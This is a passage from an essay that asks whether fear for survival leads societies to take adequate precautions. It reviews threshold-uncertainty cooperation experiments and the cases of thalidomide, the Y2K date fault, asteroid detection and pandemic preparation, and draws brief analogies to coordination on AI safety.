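Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys ten cheap chips and five costly ones, the group is safe. A player who then buys one fewer costly chip saves €1 and loses €15. Nobody gains by cheating while the others pay, so this is a coordination game. The group can still fail, because if the others buy nothing, one player can't reach 150 alone and has no reason to try.

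If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, each chip past 100 lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer (1% of the €15 loss), and every chip also pays each player €0.05, for a total of €0.20. The chip costs the buyer €1 but is worth €2 to the whole group, which makes the game a prisoners' dilemma. If all ten players buy every chip they can, each ends with €30 for certain. A player who skips the ten costly chips while the others buy theirs can expect €38, but if all of them skip the costly chips, each ends with €20.

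Barrett and Dannenberg first ran the game in 2012, with 400 students in 40 groups and four versions of the rules. Eighteen of the 20 groups that knew the threshold avoided catastrophe, while none of the 20 that didn't know it managed to. Within each set of 20, half the groups were unsure how large the loss would be, but this did not make catastrophe more likely. When one missing chip will trigger the loss, a player has good reason to buy it whether the loss is somewhat more or less than €15. This suggests that people can prevent a disaster even if they disagree about how terrible it would be, provided they agree on what prevention requires.

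The 2014 experiment, with 500 students, narrowed the range step by step while keeping its middle at 150. If the range is R chips wide, each costly chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer. That is more than the €1 price only if R is below about 15.8, so Barrett and Dannenberg expected cooperation to collapse somewhere between a range of 10 and a range of 20:

| Threshold | Value of one more costly chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who kept their pledges |
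|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 150 | €15.05 if it is the last one needed | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed where the researchers expected it to. In the 145–155 version, the other six groups still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the shared loss. When the range widened to 140–160 chips, every group suffered the loss.

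A defender of the will-to-survive argument could reasonably reply that the players risked only €15, not their lives. In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the dividing line moves outward as the loss grows. If each player stood to lose €150, the line would be at about 158 chips, and even the widest range in the experiment would produce a coordination game. People who expect to die might cooperate under far more uncertainty than students who expect to lose €15.

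The reply works best for small groups of powerful players. Each student could change the odds noticeably by supplying up to 20 of the 150 or so chips the group needed, whereas one citizen among 340 million can't, however much they want to live. A few AI companies or governments might be closer to the students' position, and Fudenberg and Koh also found that a high enough risk makes a pair of firms hold back. But nobody has run the game with a loss remotely like death, so the reply depends on the formula holding far outside the tested range.

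### Warnings that arrive midway

In that experiment, each group knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Outside the laboratory, people may live with a vague danger for years before evidence makes it clearer, and some who expect society to cope with AI are counting on such a warning. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether a late warning works. They recruited 240 people at the University of Western Australia to play a ten-round game in groups of six, and gave each player $40. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money.

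Ten groups knew the threshold was $120. The other thirty knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Before the sixth round, ten of those thirty received a surprise warning that narrowed the range to $84–156, and another ten received one that narrowed it to $108–132.

| What the players knew | Average paid by a group | Groups that paid at least $120 | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
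| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% | 61% |

The wide warning had almost no effect, but the narrow one clearly raised what groups paid in the second half of the game. It is less certain that the narrow warning helped more groups avoid the loss, because with only ten groups in each version, a gap between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. Hurlstone and colleagues think a larger experiment would probably confirm the effect.

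Even among the ten groups warned of a narrow danger range, only two paid the $132 ($22 a head) that would have guaranteed safety. At $20 a head, a group had an even chance of disaster, so each player could expect to keep about $11, whereas at $22 each would have kept $18 for certain. Free riding explains part of the shortfall, since purely selfish players should have stopped at about $125, almost exactly where these groups stopped. But the proposals, which cost nothing to make, also centred on $120, the middle of the danger range, even though the groups could have proposed the safe $132.

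Another result from the same experiment favors the argument. If players were purely selfish, groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240 should have paid about $11 in total. Real groups paid $101, so economic models that assume pure self-interest can badly underestimate how much people will contribute.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, then tested a warning that contained worse news. They recruited 750 people online, put them in groups of five and gave each player 40 tokens. Some groups played the first five rounds believing the threshold lay between 50 and 150 tokens. They then learned it was close to 150, within 15 tokens for some groups and within 5 for others.

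Payments jumped after the warning, and nearly all the warned groups passed 100 tokens, the level they had first expected to need. But only 28% of the groups with the vaguer warning and 36% of those with the sharper one reached 150. Groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the beginning did about as well, at 28%.

The arithmetic explains much of this. Five players can add at most 100 tokens in five rounds, because each can give no more than 4 per round. A group that had paid 50 by the time of the warning, which was the sensible pace for the danger it had expected, could reach 150 only if every player gave the maximum in every remaining round.

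High cost was an obstacle even without uncertainty. Every group that knew it needed 100 tokens paid them, but only 64% of the groups that knew they needed 150 did. A player who helps to reach 150 gives up three-quarters of their money and keeps 10 tokens, only 6 more than the 4 kept by a player in a group that pays nothing. Few people propose spending on that scale to make AI safe, and Jones's baseline came to less than a sixth of income.

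### Disasters along the way

The warnings in these experiments gave people information without harming them. A warning shot also does damage, and many people expect the damage to be what finally moves a society to act. Milinski and Innocenti (2026) tested this on 540 students at the University of Nottingham in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders overloading*. The students played Milinski's original game in pounds, with a 90% risk of losing everything if the group missed its £120 target.

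Thirty groups played the ordinary game. Sixty others also had targets to meet by the end of rounds 2, 4, 6 and 8, and suffered a simulated disaster each time they missed one. Each disaster cost every member £1 in half of these groups, while in the other half the cost per member rose from £1 to £4, £8 and finally £16. Groups that met every target avoided the disasters at no extra cost, because the same contributions counted towards the final £120.

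Payments rose as a disaster approached and fell once it had passed. Only 9 of the 30 groups with small losses and 12 of the 30 with growing losses avoided every disaster. In the end, about as many groups reached £120 with disasters as without them. Four groups lost so much in the later disasters that they missed the final target too.

Everyone knew from the start when these disasters would come and what they would cost, so the players learned nothing new from them. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that suffering a loss is enough to make people cooperate. We can learn little from it about a disaster that convinces doubters that a danger exists, the kind of warning shot MacAskill had in mind.

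Milinski and Innocenti blame the failures on "extortioners", players who gave less than their £20 share and left the others to make up the difference. The Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* (2026) says they make up around 40% of participants and describes them as a fixed type whom nobody can discipline. The 40% figure comes from earlier experiments; in this experiment, 190 of the 540 players (35%) underpaid.

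The label "extortioner" is also harsher than the evidence supports, since it covers even a player who gave £18. Groups with many underpayers fail more often partly because of arithmetic, as six players who each give £20 always succeed. First-round contributions predicted total contributions, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.61, but that leaves considerable room for people to change. Nobody tried to discipline the underpayers. The disasters hit every member of a group equally, and a fine on underpayers alone might have worked quite differently.

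The number of underpayers barely changed with the size of the threatened losses. There were 65 among the 180 players in the ordinary game, 65 with small disasters and 60 with growing ones. Groups reached the target when other players made up the shortfall. In the ordinary game, one group with four underpayers succeeded because one of the remaining two players gave their entire £40 and the other gave £28.

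Some players protect themselves rather than the group if the rules allow it. Corvinus University of Budapest's *Wealthy protect themselves from climate risks* (2026) describes an experiment with more than 7,500 people in 34 countries, who played in groups of four that each included two rich players. The rich were more likely to pay for protection that covered only themselves, which left the poor exposed. They wanted to avoid the loss as strongly as the will-to-survive argument assumes, but this didn't lead to protection for everyone. No one could buy private protection from a danger that would kill all of humanity, so this problem is more likely to arise with smaller disasters.

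### What talking changes

The Nottingham students could not communicate, but Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) let some players do so in a very limited way in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. They recruited 351 students in Kunming, in southern China, for a similar ten-round game with a known target and a 50% risk of loss. In about half the groups, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, such as whether they expected the group to succeed, and everyone in the group saw the anonymous answers.

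Communication raised the success rate from just over 50% to more than 90% in groups of three, and from over 30% to 60% in groups of seven. In groups of eleven it rose from around 10% to around 20%, but there were only eight groups in each condition, so the difference is roughly one group. Larger groups did worse with or without communication, so the result may not extend to a whole society. Wang and colleagues found much the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with volunteers from northern China and then with people from 33 countries.

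The players who gave least took little notice of the messages, and the benefit came from everyone else. Without communication, groups that fell behind tended to give up and finished far short of the target. Groups that could communicate kept paying, and when they failed, they usually failed narrowly. Their players were also too pessimistic. When asked whether a group that missed the target would lose its money, they answered yes 61% of the time, though the true chance was 50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a little unwarranted fear may promote action. Schubert thought so too when he described speakers who turn warnings into flat predictions. However, Wang and colleagues put the question only to groups that could communicate, so the fear may not be what made those groups pay more.

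Promises can also help a group recover from a bad start. Hurlstone and colleagues describe another experiment with a known target, in which a computer forced three poor players to give the maximum for three rounds while three rich players gave nothing. Once the players could choose for themselves, the groups kept to that pattern. But when players could announce what they meant to give, the rich signalled that they would make up the difference, the poor believed them, and the groups avoided the loss much more often.

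Barrett and Dannenberg's players could also make pledges, but these didn't prevent the loss in groups that faced a wide range of possible thresholds. Only 18% of players kept their word when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200. In a coordination game, a promise gives the others a reason to pay, which gives the person who made it a reason to keep it, but in a prisoners' dilemma that person still gains by breaking it. Talks between AI companies or governments would face the same difficulty if nobody knew how much safety work was enough.

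### What the games leave out

In *How well do economic games model collective climate action?*, Martin, Timmons and Lunn (2026) reviewed 165 studies that used games to examine cooperation on climate change. Of these, 92 used only students, and 21 included people from groups of particular interest, such as policymakers or workers in affected industries. Two of the studies compared what people did in a game with how much they gave to cut real carbon emissions, and found that behaviour in the game may be a poor predictor of giving.

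The players had little money at stake. In Hurlstone and colleagues' Australian experiment, the average player took home about $20, half of it a fee for turning up. People might try much harder to save their lives, so a defender of the will-to-survive argument can reasonably treat these results as the least that people would do.

Other features of the games make cooperation easier than it would be outside the experiments. Experimenters usually check that players understand the rules before play begins, so the danger is clear to them. No player disputes that the loss is real or earns a living from its cause. Players also protect themselves by paying into a fund, whereas averting a real danger often means stopping something profitable. Martin and colleagues cite tentative evidence that groups find the target harder to reach when members can take money out of the fund as well as put it in.

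The games also have no firms and no governments. Shareholders may remove a company's directors for holding back while a rival goes ahead, a pressure that students in a laboratory don't face. Governments can make everybody pay, which none of these players could do. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when fear of the threshold fails to produce cooperation, countries need ways to enforce it, and they point to the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

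## Threats that were easy to see: thalidomide, the year 2000 date fault and asteroids

In the laboratory games, every player knew about the danger before the first round. People seldom know about real threats that early, but some threats are much easier to see, and those should be the will-to-survive argument's best cases. Thalidomide, a sedative, left thousands of babies without fully formed arms or legs. The year 2000 date fault had a fixed deadline. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path many years before it reaches Earth. Societies responded to all three, though not equally fast or fully.

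### Thalidomide

Chemie Grünenthal, a family-owned West German company, began selling thalidomide in November 1957 under the name Contergan. According to *The History of Thalidomide*, the company relied on limited laboratory work and clinical trials in which the doctors or the patients knew who was getting the drug. West Germans could buy it without a prescription, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. It eventually went on sale in 46 countries. Advertisements called it completely safe until November 1961, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis*.

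The first sound warning about thalidomide concerned nerve damage in patients taking it, not harm to babies. In October 1959 a neurologist, R. Voss, diagnosed polyneuritis (damage to many nerves at once) in three patients who had taken the drug. Leslie Florence, a British doctor, later wrote to the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had used it for between eight months and two years. According to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*, they had tingling in the feet and then the hands, cold extremities, cramps at night and sometimes an unsteady walk. The German drug bulletin arznei-telegramm reports that well over 100 cases of nerve damage had come to light while advertisements still described the drug as a harmless sleeping pill.

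How Grünenthal's staff handled these reports became the subject of a criminal trial. According to the Sydney Morning Herald, prosecutors alleged that staff had lied to doctors who asked questions and paid others to write favourably about the drug. The nine defendants denied this and said they had acted promptly on the nerve damage. The court ended the trial in 1970 without a verdict, after the company had agreed to pay 100 million marks in compensation. But the drug stayed on the market for 25 months after Voss's diagnosis, which alone counts against the company. Some of the people who might have stopped it were also making a lot of money from the company. *Before thalidomide* puts the profit share of Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's head of research, at more than 1.9 million marks between 1951 and 1961, although that money came from other products too.

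The birth defects caused by thalidomide were hard to miss. Around 1960, doctors in West Germany and neighbouring countries began to see many babies with phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the hands grow almost directly from the shoulders. They did not know the cause, and people suspected heredity, pollution and fallout from nuclear tests. Thalidomide, a sleeping pill, does this damage between about the 35th and 49th days of pregnancy, so nearly eight months passed before anyone could see it, and by then few people would have suspected the pill.

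Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, first suspected thalidomide on 11 November 1961. By his own account, reproduced in Whonamedit, a dictionary of medical names, he telephoned Grünenthal by 16 November and argued for ten more days with the company, health officials and other experts before Grünenthal withdrew the drug. He gave newspapers much of the credit for the withdrawal. William McBride, an obstetrician in Sydney, had reached the same conclusion, and the news from Australia reached Distillers, the drug's British seller, on 21 November.

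The withdrawal took ten days, which is about as fast as a defender of the will-to-survive argument could ask for. It still came too late for some 5,000 children in West Germany and at least 10,000 worldwide, according to *The Duogynon controversy and ignorance production in post-thalidomide West Germany*. Babies harmed by the drug continued to be born until the following summer, to women who had taken it just before the withdrawal.

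The two responses make a useful comparison because the drug, the company and the authorities were the same. Numb feet have many causes, so a company can dispute each case for years. A sudden run of babies born without arms has few innocent explanations, and once Lenz had found the cause, the company could not keep disputing it for long. The comparison is imperfect because the birth defects were also far worse than the nerve damage, and people may have reacted to their severity as much as to their visibility. The nerve damage also didn't prove that the drug would harm a foetus. Even so, if Grünenthal had withdrawn thalidomide in 1960 to protect its adult users, many of the children would have escaped harm too.

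The United States largely escaped the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 1960, and one of the first applications she reviewed came from Merrell, which wanted to sell thalidomide in America. A law that Congress passed in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe. The company could start selling if the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, but Kelsey kept objecting. The FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* says she refused approval because the evidence was inadequate, despite constant pressure from the company, and WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) adds that she rejected a second set of studies. European pharmacies had begun to restrict the drug to prescriptions because of the nerve damage, but that news took months to reach the FDA.

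In February 1961 Kelsey read Florence's letter and raised it with Merrell, which called the evidence inconclusive. She reasoned that a drug that harmed adult nerves might also harm a foetus, and asked for proof that it was safe in pregnancy. The company complained of a "fussy, stubborn, unreasonable bureaucrat" (quoted in Hektoen International, 2017) and gave up its application only in March 1962, four months after the drug was withdrawn in Germany. Meanwhile it had given samples to American doctors, as the law allowed, and at least 17 American babies were born with defects. If the rate had matched West Germany's, there would have been about 16,000.

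Kelsey's refusal was a success for precaution, but it fits the will-to-survive argument poorly. She acted before anyone had connected the drug with birth defects, so visible harm to babies did not prompt her. People in the 46 countries that sold thalidomide wanted healthy children just as much as Americans did. But Americans had an official with the legal power to refuse the drug, a power that existed because of an earlier poisoning, and they were lucky that she used it.

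The United States, the country that had suffered least, was quick to reform its drug law. Helen Taussig, an American heart specialist, heard about the deformities from a student in January 1962 and, as *Helen B. Taussig (1898-1986)* recounts, crossed the Atlantic to investigate. A drug bill was stuck in Congress until the *Washington Post* published Kelsey's story that July. It passed in October, eleven months after Lenz's telephone call. The new law made companies prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe, ended approval by default, and required doctors to get consent from patients in drug trials. West Germany, which had one of the world's largest drug industries and a government friendly to it, didn't pass a law requiring comparable proof until 1976.

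### The year 2000 date fault

Early programmers saved scarce memory by storing years as two digits, which worked as long as every year began with 19. To find the age of someone born in 1940, a program running in 1999 subtracted 40 from 99 and got 59. A year later it would subtract 40 from 00 and get −40. Banks, hospitals, airlines and power companies depended on such programs, and nobody could be sure beforehand which programs would only print a wrong date and which would stop working.

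Bob Bemer, an American programmer, published a warning about the year 2000 date fault in 1971. Most computer owners ignored the problem until the 1990s, and President Clinton set up a council to coordinate the American repairs only in February 1998, with less than two years to go. A delay of 27 years would have been disastrous against most threats, but this one was tolerable because managers could count back from the deadline to work out how late they could safely start. Nobody can do that for AI, because people disagree about when it might become dangerous.

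The repair was tedious rather than difficult. Programmers could expand every stored year to four digits, or have the program read low two-digit years as 2000s and high ones as 1900s. Each owner also had a selfish reason to pay for the repair. A bank that fixed its software kept its accounts running whatever other banks did, so the free riding that ruined so many of the laboratory groups was much less tempting. Some of the temptation remained, because a factory with repaired software could still lose its electricity or its suppliers if other companies failed to fix theirs. In 1998 Congress dealt with part of that problem by giving companies some legal protection when they told one another how ready they were.

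Gartner, a research firm, estimated that the world would spend $300–600 billion on the year 2000 date fault, or 1–2% of one year's world output. The US Commerce Department put the American share at about $100 billion, roughly $365 per person. Some people also made private preparations, which might have helped a household through a power cut but did nothing to prevent one. In a national survey that *Wired* reported in early 1999, 21% of Americans had considered stockpiling food and water.

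Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People still disagree about whether repairs had averted a disaster or the alarm had been false, because the two would have looked much the same. Italy, South Korea and Russia had started late and spent far less than the United States or Britain, but they fared little worse. Many small American firms had done nothing and were fine. The Australian economist John Quiggin concluded that much of the money was wasted, and that waiting to repair whatever broke would have been cheaper for most systems.

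The comparison between countries is weaker evidence than it seems. Countries that spent little generally relied less on old, custom-built programs. They also bought software that American companies had already corrected, and could use the tools and lists of known faults that the early starters had paid for. A late starter may therefore have needed to spend little because others had already spent so much. The small firms are better evidence for Quiggin, but they mostly ran standard software on recent machines, so their experience is weak evidence about a bank with decades of its own code.

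Waiting for things to break also works only if people notice when they do. From January 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, got the ages of pregnant women wrong and gave more than 150 of them false estimates of the risk that their baby had Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the mistake until May.

So the fault was real, and some of the spending on it was probably unnecessary. Precautions can still be adequate when some of the money is wasted, because their adequacy depends on what people knew beforehand. In 1999 the American economy produced about $9.6 trillion. If the repairs removed a 10% chance of losing a tenth of that, they were worth $96 billion, close to what they cost. Nobody knew the true odds, but 10% was a plausible guess for a fault in nearly every large organisation in the country. A bigger problem with this case is that few people expected the fault to kill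 them. Most of the money came from organisations protecting their business, so it is better evidence of caution about profits than of the will to survive.

### Asteroids

An asteroid a kilometre across could cause a global disaster, and nobody makes money from asteroids or has a reason to dispute the danger. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, the geologist Walter Alvarez and two colleagues published evidence that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Astronomy's *How we track near-Earth asteroids* (2025) traces the organised search to 1994, when people watched a comet hit Jupiter. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and it had done so by 2011, about 30 years after the first good evidence. NASA (2025) counted 874 of them, with about 50 still to find.

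Progress with smaller asteroids has been slower. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least 140 metres across, which could destroy a city or a region, by 2020. Physics Today's *NASA will not meet goal of finding 90% of near-Earth asteroids* (2014) reports that the agency had found about 10% by 2014, even though funding for the search had risen tenfold in five years, and that its inspector general blamed too few staff and poor organisation. By April 2025 the share was about 45%. ESA's *40 000 near Earth asteroids discovered* gives only about 30% for those between 100 and 300 metres, which are harder to spot.

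The search was unfinished despite public support for it. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) cites a poll in which six in ten Americans called asteroid monitoring a top priority for the agency. It also found that the planetary defence office still had one full-time civil servant in charge, as in 2014. A shortage of money had delayed the launch of NEO Surveyor, the space telescope meant to finish the search, from 2026 to 2028 and raised its cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. These shortages persisted even after an 18-metre object exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in 2013 and injured more than 1,000 people.

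NEO Surveyor will need 10 to 12 years in space, so NASA will probably reach Congress's goal about 20 years late. An asteroid of 140 metres or more strikes Earth roughly once in 20,000 years, and about half of them are undiscovered, so the chance that an undiscovered one will strike in those 20 years is about 1 in 2,000. A country can sensibly take its time over a risk this small, and the United States looked first for the asteroids that could have ended civilisation.

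Finding an asteroid is useful only if somebody can then do something about it. In September 2022 NASA deliberately crashed a spacecraft called DART into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that orbits a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes, by 33 minutes. NASA had set 73 seconds as the minimum change for success.

The push changed the asteroid's speed by less than three millimetres a second. The same change to a single asteroid heading for Earth would shift it by about 85 kilometres a year, or some 250 if the resulting change in the length of each orbit is included. The Earth's radius is about 6,400 kilometres, so one DART-sized blow might have to land 25 years ahead to turn a direct hit into a miss. Larger or repeated blows would shorten that time, but the method would still depend on an early search and an available spacecraft.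 The Washington Times (2026) reported that NASA's planetary defence officer acknowledged in February 2026 that no spacecraft was ready.

Asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. A survey telescope in Chile spotted it on 27 December 2024, and within hours of the announcement three monitoring centres had flagged a possible impact on 22 December 2032. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probability passed 1% in late January, that the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official impact notice on 29 January, and that observatories around the world shared the work of observing the asteroid as it faded. The chance of an impact peaked at 3.1%, or 1 in 32, according to *2024 YR4* (2026). It fell below 1% on 20 February, and further observations soon ruled out an impact.

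Good measurements usually produce this rise and fall, though it looks like confusion. Early observations leave a long strip of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. If the strip is 400,000 kilometres long and the Earth, at 12,700 kilometres across, lies within it, the chance of a hit is around 3%. Better observations shorten the strip, so as long as the Earth remains inside, it takes up a larger share and the probability rises. Once the strip no longer includes the Earth, the probability drops to zero.

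Astronomers were somewhat lucky that the asteroid was not smaller. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (2026) calculates that a similar object about 10 metres across would have become too faint for ground telescopes before they could show whether it would hit, and only the James Webb Space Telescope could have settled the question. For a while, 2024 YR4 had a 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon in 2032. NASA (2026) ruled that out in March 2026, after Webb had made some of the faintest asteroid observations ever, and now expects it to pass about 21,200 kilometres from the Moon.

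This was an excellent response, but it required little more than telescope time. No government had to decide whether to pay for a deflection mission against a 3% risk. The 2026 budget request for planetary defence better shows how firm the commitment is. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) asked for $304 million for 2026, nearly nine-tenths of it for the NEO Surveyor space telescope, and planned to cut the total to about $80 million a year after the telescope's launch. The same request would have ended a mission to study Apophis, an asteroid larger than the Empire State Building that will pass within 20,000 miles of Earth in 2029.

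For 2027, the White House proposed to cut NASA's planetary science by 26%. Villafranca (2026) reported in *FY2027 Appropriations Update* that a House committee refused the cut and set aside $283.7 million to keep the NEO Surveyor telescope on schedule. Smith (2026) reported in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that a Senate subcommittee also rejected the administration's cuts to NASA, but that neither chamber had passed its bill as of 12 November. The telescope was still under construction in late October, when NASA (2026) announced that the sunshade was ready.

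### Who paid and who profited

| Threat | Who bore the cost | Who profited from the hazard | Did people know the remedy? | From first sound warning to adequate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: nerve damage | Long-term users | Grünenthal and other sellers | Yes: stop selling it | 25 months, and then because of the birth defects |
| Thalidomide: birth defects | Children and their families | Grünenthal and other sellers | Yes, once they knew the cause | 10 days in West Germany |
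| Year 2000 date fault | Owners of computers and their customers | Nobody, though consultants profited from the repairs | Yes | Almost 29 years, just before the deadline |
| Asteroids over 1 km | Taxpayers, for the search | Nobody | Search yes; deflection untested until 2022 | About 31 years to find 90% |
| Asteroids over 140 m | Taxpayers, for the search | Nobody | Search yes; deflection untested until 2022 | Unfinished 21 years after the law |

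Thalidomide was profitable, which helps to explain the 25 months of nerve damage. Nobody opposed the work on asteroids, but it was still slow because no particular year seemed urgent. Nobody opposed fixing the date fault either, and that work had a deadline and system owners who would suffer if they neglected it.

People did not have to give up much to be safe from any of these threats. Doctors had other sedatives to prescribe, companies kept their computers, and the American planetary defence budget is less than a dollar per person a year.

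## Pandemics: weak preparation and strong late reaction

Governments had spent very little on preparing for a pandemic, although experts had warned of one for years. When Covid-19 spread in the spring of 2020, people closed schools, shut their businesses and stayed away from dying relatives. They gave up far more to avoid the disease than they had ever spent on finding asteroids or fixing the Y2K bug. The will to survive led to much stronger precautions once people were dying than it had beforehand.

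### SARS and the years of warning

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease of the lungs, appeared in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials played it down for months. A doctor who had treated patients in Guangzhou carried the virus to a hotel in Hong Kong, and other guests took it to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. On 12 March 2003 the World Health Organization (WHO) issued a global alert. Hospitals isolated patients, health workers traced and quarantined their contacts, and the outbreak was over by 5 July. SARS had infected about 8,100 people and killed 774.

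Once the alert was out, the response to SARS was adequate precaution, and doctors managed it without a vaccine or an effective drug. They were also lucky that SARS patients infected others mainly after becoming seriously ill, so hospitals could stop most of the spread by isolating people who were plainly sick. People with Covid-19, by contrast, are often infectious before they feel ill, and some never feel ill.

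Earlier outbreaks did serve as warnings, but mostly to the places they hit. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* is too harsh on those places when it treats SARS as a smaller disaster from which people learned nothing. Taiwan, which had suffered from SARS, began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019. South Korea lost 38 people in 2015 to MERS, another coronavirus disease, and then changed its law so that laboratories could use new tests quickly. By the end of February 2020 it was testing thousands of people a day.

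Elsewhere, governments had many warnings. British ministers had long ranked pandemic influenza among the gravest risks to the country, and an exercise in 2016 showed that their plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. In 2019 the US health department simulated a flu that started in China and killed 586,000 Americans, and found that agencies did not know who was in charge. That September, a panel set up by the WHO and the World Bank complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend money in response to an outbreak and lose interest once it has passed.

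American budgets followed that cycle. Federal grants that prepared state and local health departments for emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2019, before allowing for inflation, and a similar programme for hospitals shrank by about half. The government handed out some 85 million N95 masks from the national stockpile during the swine flu pandemic of 2009 and never replaced most of them. A team in Houston had a SARS vaccine ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find anyone to pay for the trials. Officials had some reason to be cautious about spending, since the American swine flu programme of 1976 had vaccinated millions against a pandemic that never came.

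It was also unclear which countries were well prepared. In October 2019 two American research groups and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the Global Health Security Index, which scored 195 countries on their laboratories, laws, hospitals and plans. The United States came first with 83.5 points out of 100 and Britain second with 77.9. New Zealand was 35th and Vietnam 50th. In the first year of the pandemic, the United States and Britain had some of the highest death rates in the rich world, while New Zealand and Vietnam had hardly any deaths.

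The index came with a warning that no country was fully prepared, and researchers who later corrected for age and unreported deaths found that countries with higher scores did somewhat better on average, though the United States was a glaring exception. But a comparison of 177 countries found that preparedness scores explained little of the difference in infection rates. Countries whose people trusted one another and their governments had fewer infections. The index measured a country's capacity to respond, but could not properly measure whether its leaders would act in time or whether the public would follow their advice.

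### What voters reward

Politicians who fund preparation spend money now on a disaster that may come after they leave office. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters give them any credit for this. It studied floods, storms, fires and earthquakes rather than epidemics, but the political problem is much the same.

The study combined county-level results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending in each county. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. It then compared each county with itself at other elections, after removing each year's nationwide effects, so a county's lasting political loyalties could not distort the result.

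Healy and Malhotra found that disaster relief spending won votes for the president's party, but they detected no such effect from preparedness spending. When relief in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party's vote share rose by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of roughly $27,000 per extra vote.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the value of preparedness. Where preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles was 1% higher, damage in the next cycle was about 0.105% lower. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so that saved $49.4 million. The extra 1% cost $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37. Flood walls also keep working in later cycles. Including those later savings, and allowing for wear and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere, they put the total saving at about $15 per dollar.

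The $15 figure is imprecise, since the usual margin of error for the saving in the first cycle runs from about $1.60 to $13. It is also an average, and the next project would probably do less good than those already built. But even at the bottom of the range, each dollar spent on preparedness eventually saved more than $3 in property and crops, without counting lives. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, or almost $16 on relief for every dollar on preparedness.

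Healy and Malhotra found little support for the explanation that voters don't think ahead. Voters ignored even preparedness projects that a president started and finished within one term. They also ignored relief that went to a whole community, such as money for clearing debris, and rewarded only payments that went directly to individuals. This looks more like the free riding in the laboratory games than like indifference to danger, because people valued what they received themselves and gave little credit for protection they shared with everyone else.

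However, a 2022 study by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, summarised in 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, found more public interest in preparedness than legislators assume. The two findings can both be right, because a voter may want flood walls but not know which politician paid for them, or whether last winter's storm would have flooded the town without them. If so, politicians neglect preparation partly because they misjudge what voters want, which is easier to correct than voter indifference.

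Pandemic preparation is even harder to see than a flood wall. When health workers stop an outbreak in its first week, the money spent has no visible result. Relief is very visible. In 2020 the US Treasury sent most Americans payments of up to $1,200, and President Trump's name appeared on the cheques. Congress eventually approved about $4.6 trillion in Covid relief, several thousand times what the federal government had been spending each year on those grants to health departments.

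### The reaction that forecasters missed

The speed of an epidemic depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and about 59,000 in the tenth round of infection. If R is 0.7, a thousand cases shrink to about 28 in ten rounds. If R is exactly 1, the number of new cases stays steady.

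R0 is the value of R at the start, before anyone is immune or careful. For the first form of Covid it was about 3 to 4. Had nobody changed their behaviour, infections would have kept growing until roughly 70% of people were immune, and the epidemic would have carried on past that point before it died down. In February 2020, people who knew these figures and the poor state of preparation had good reason to fear the worst. Metaculus, a forecasting website, put the chance that the virus would reach billions of people at 19%. *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks*, written a few months later, collects forecasts from those weeks that had turned out too gloomy:

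| Forecast in early 2020 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Wei Dai, a computer engineer, on 1 March: half the world infected and 190–760 million dead | About 15 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021 |
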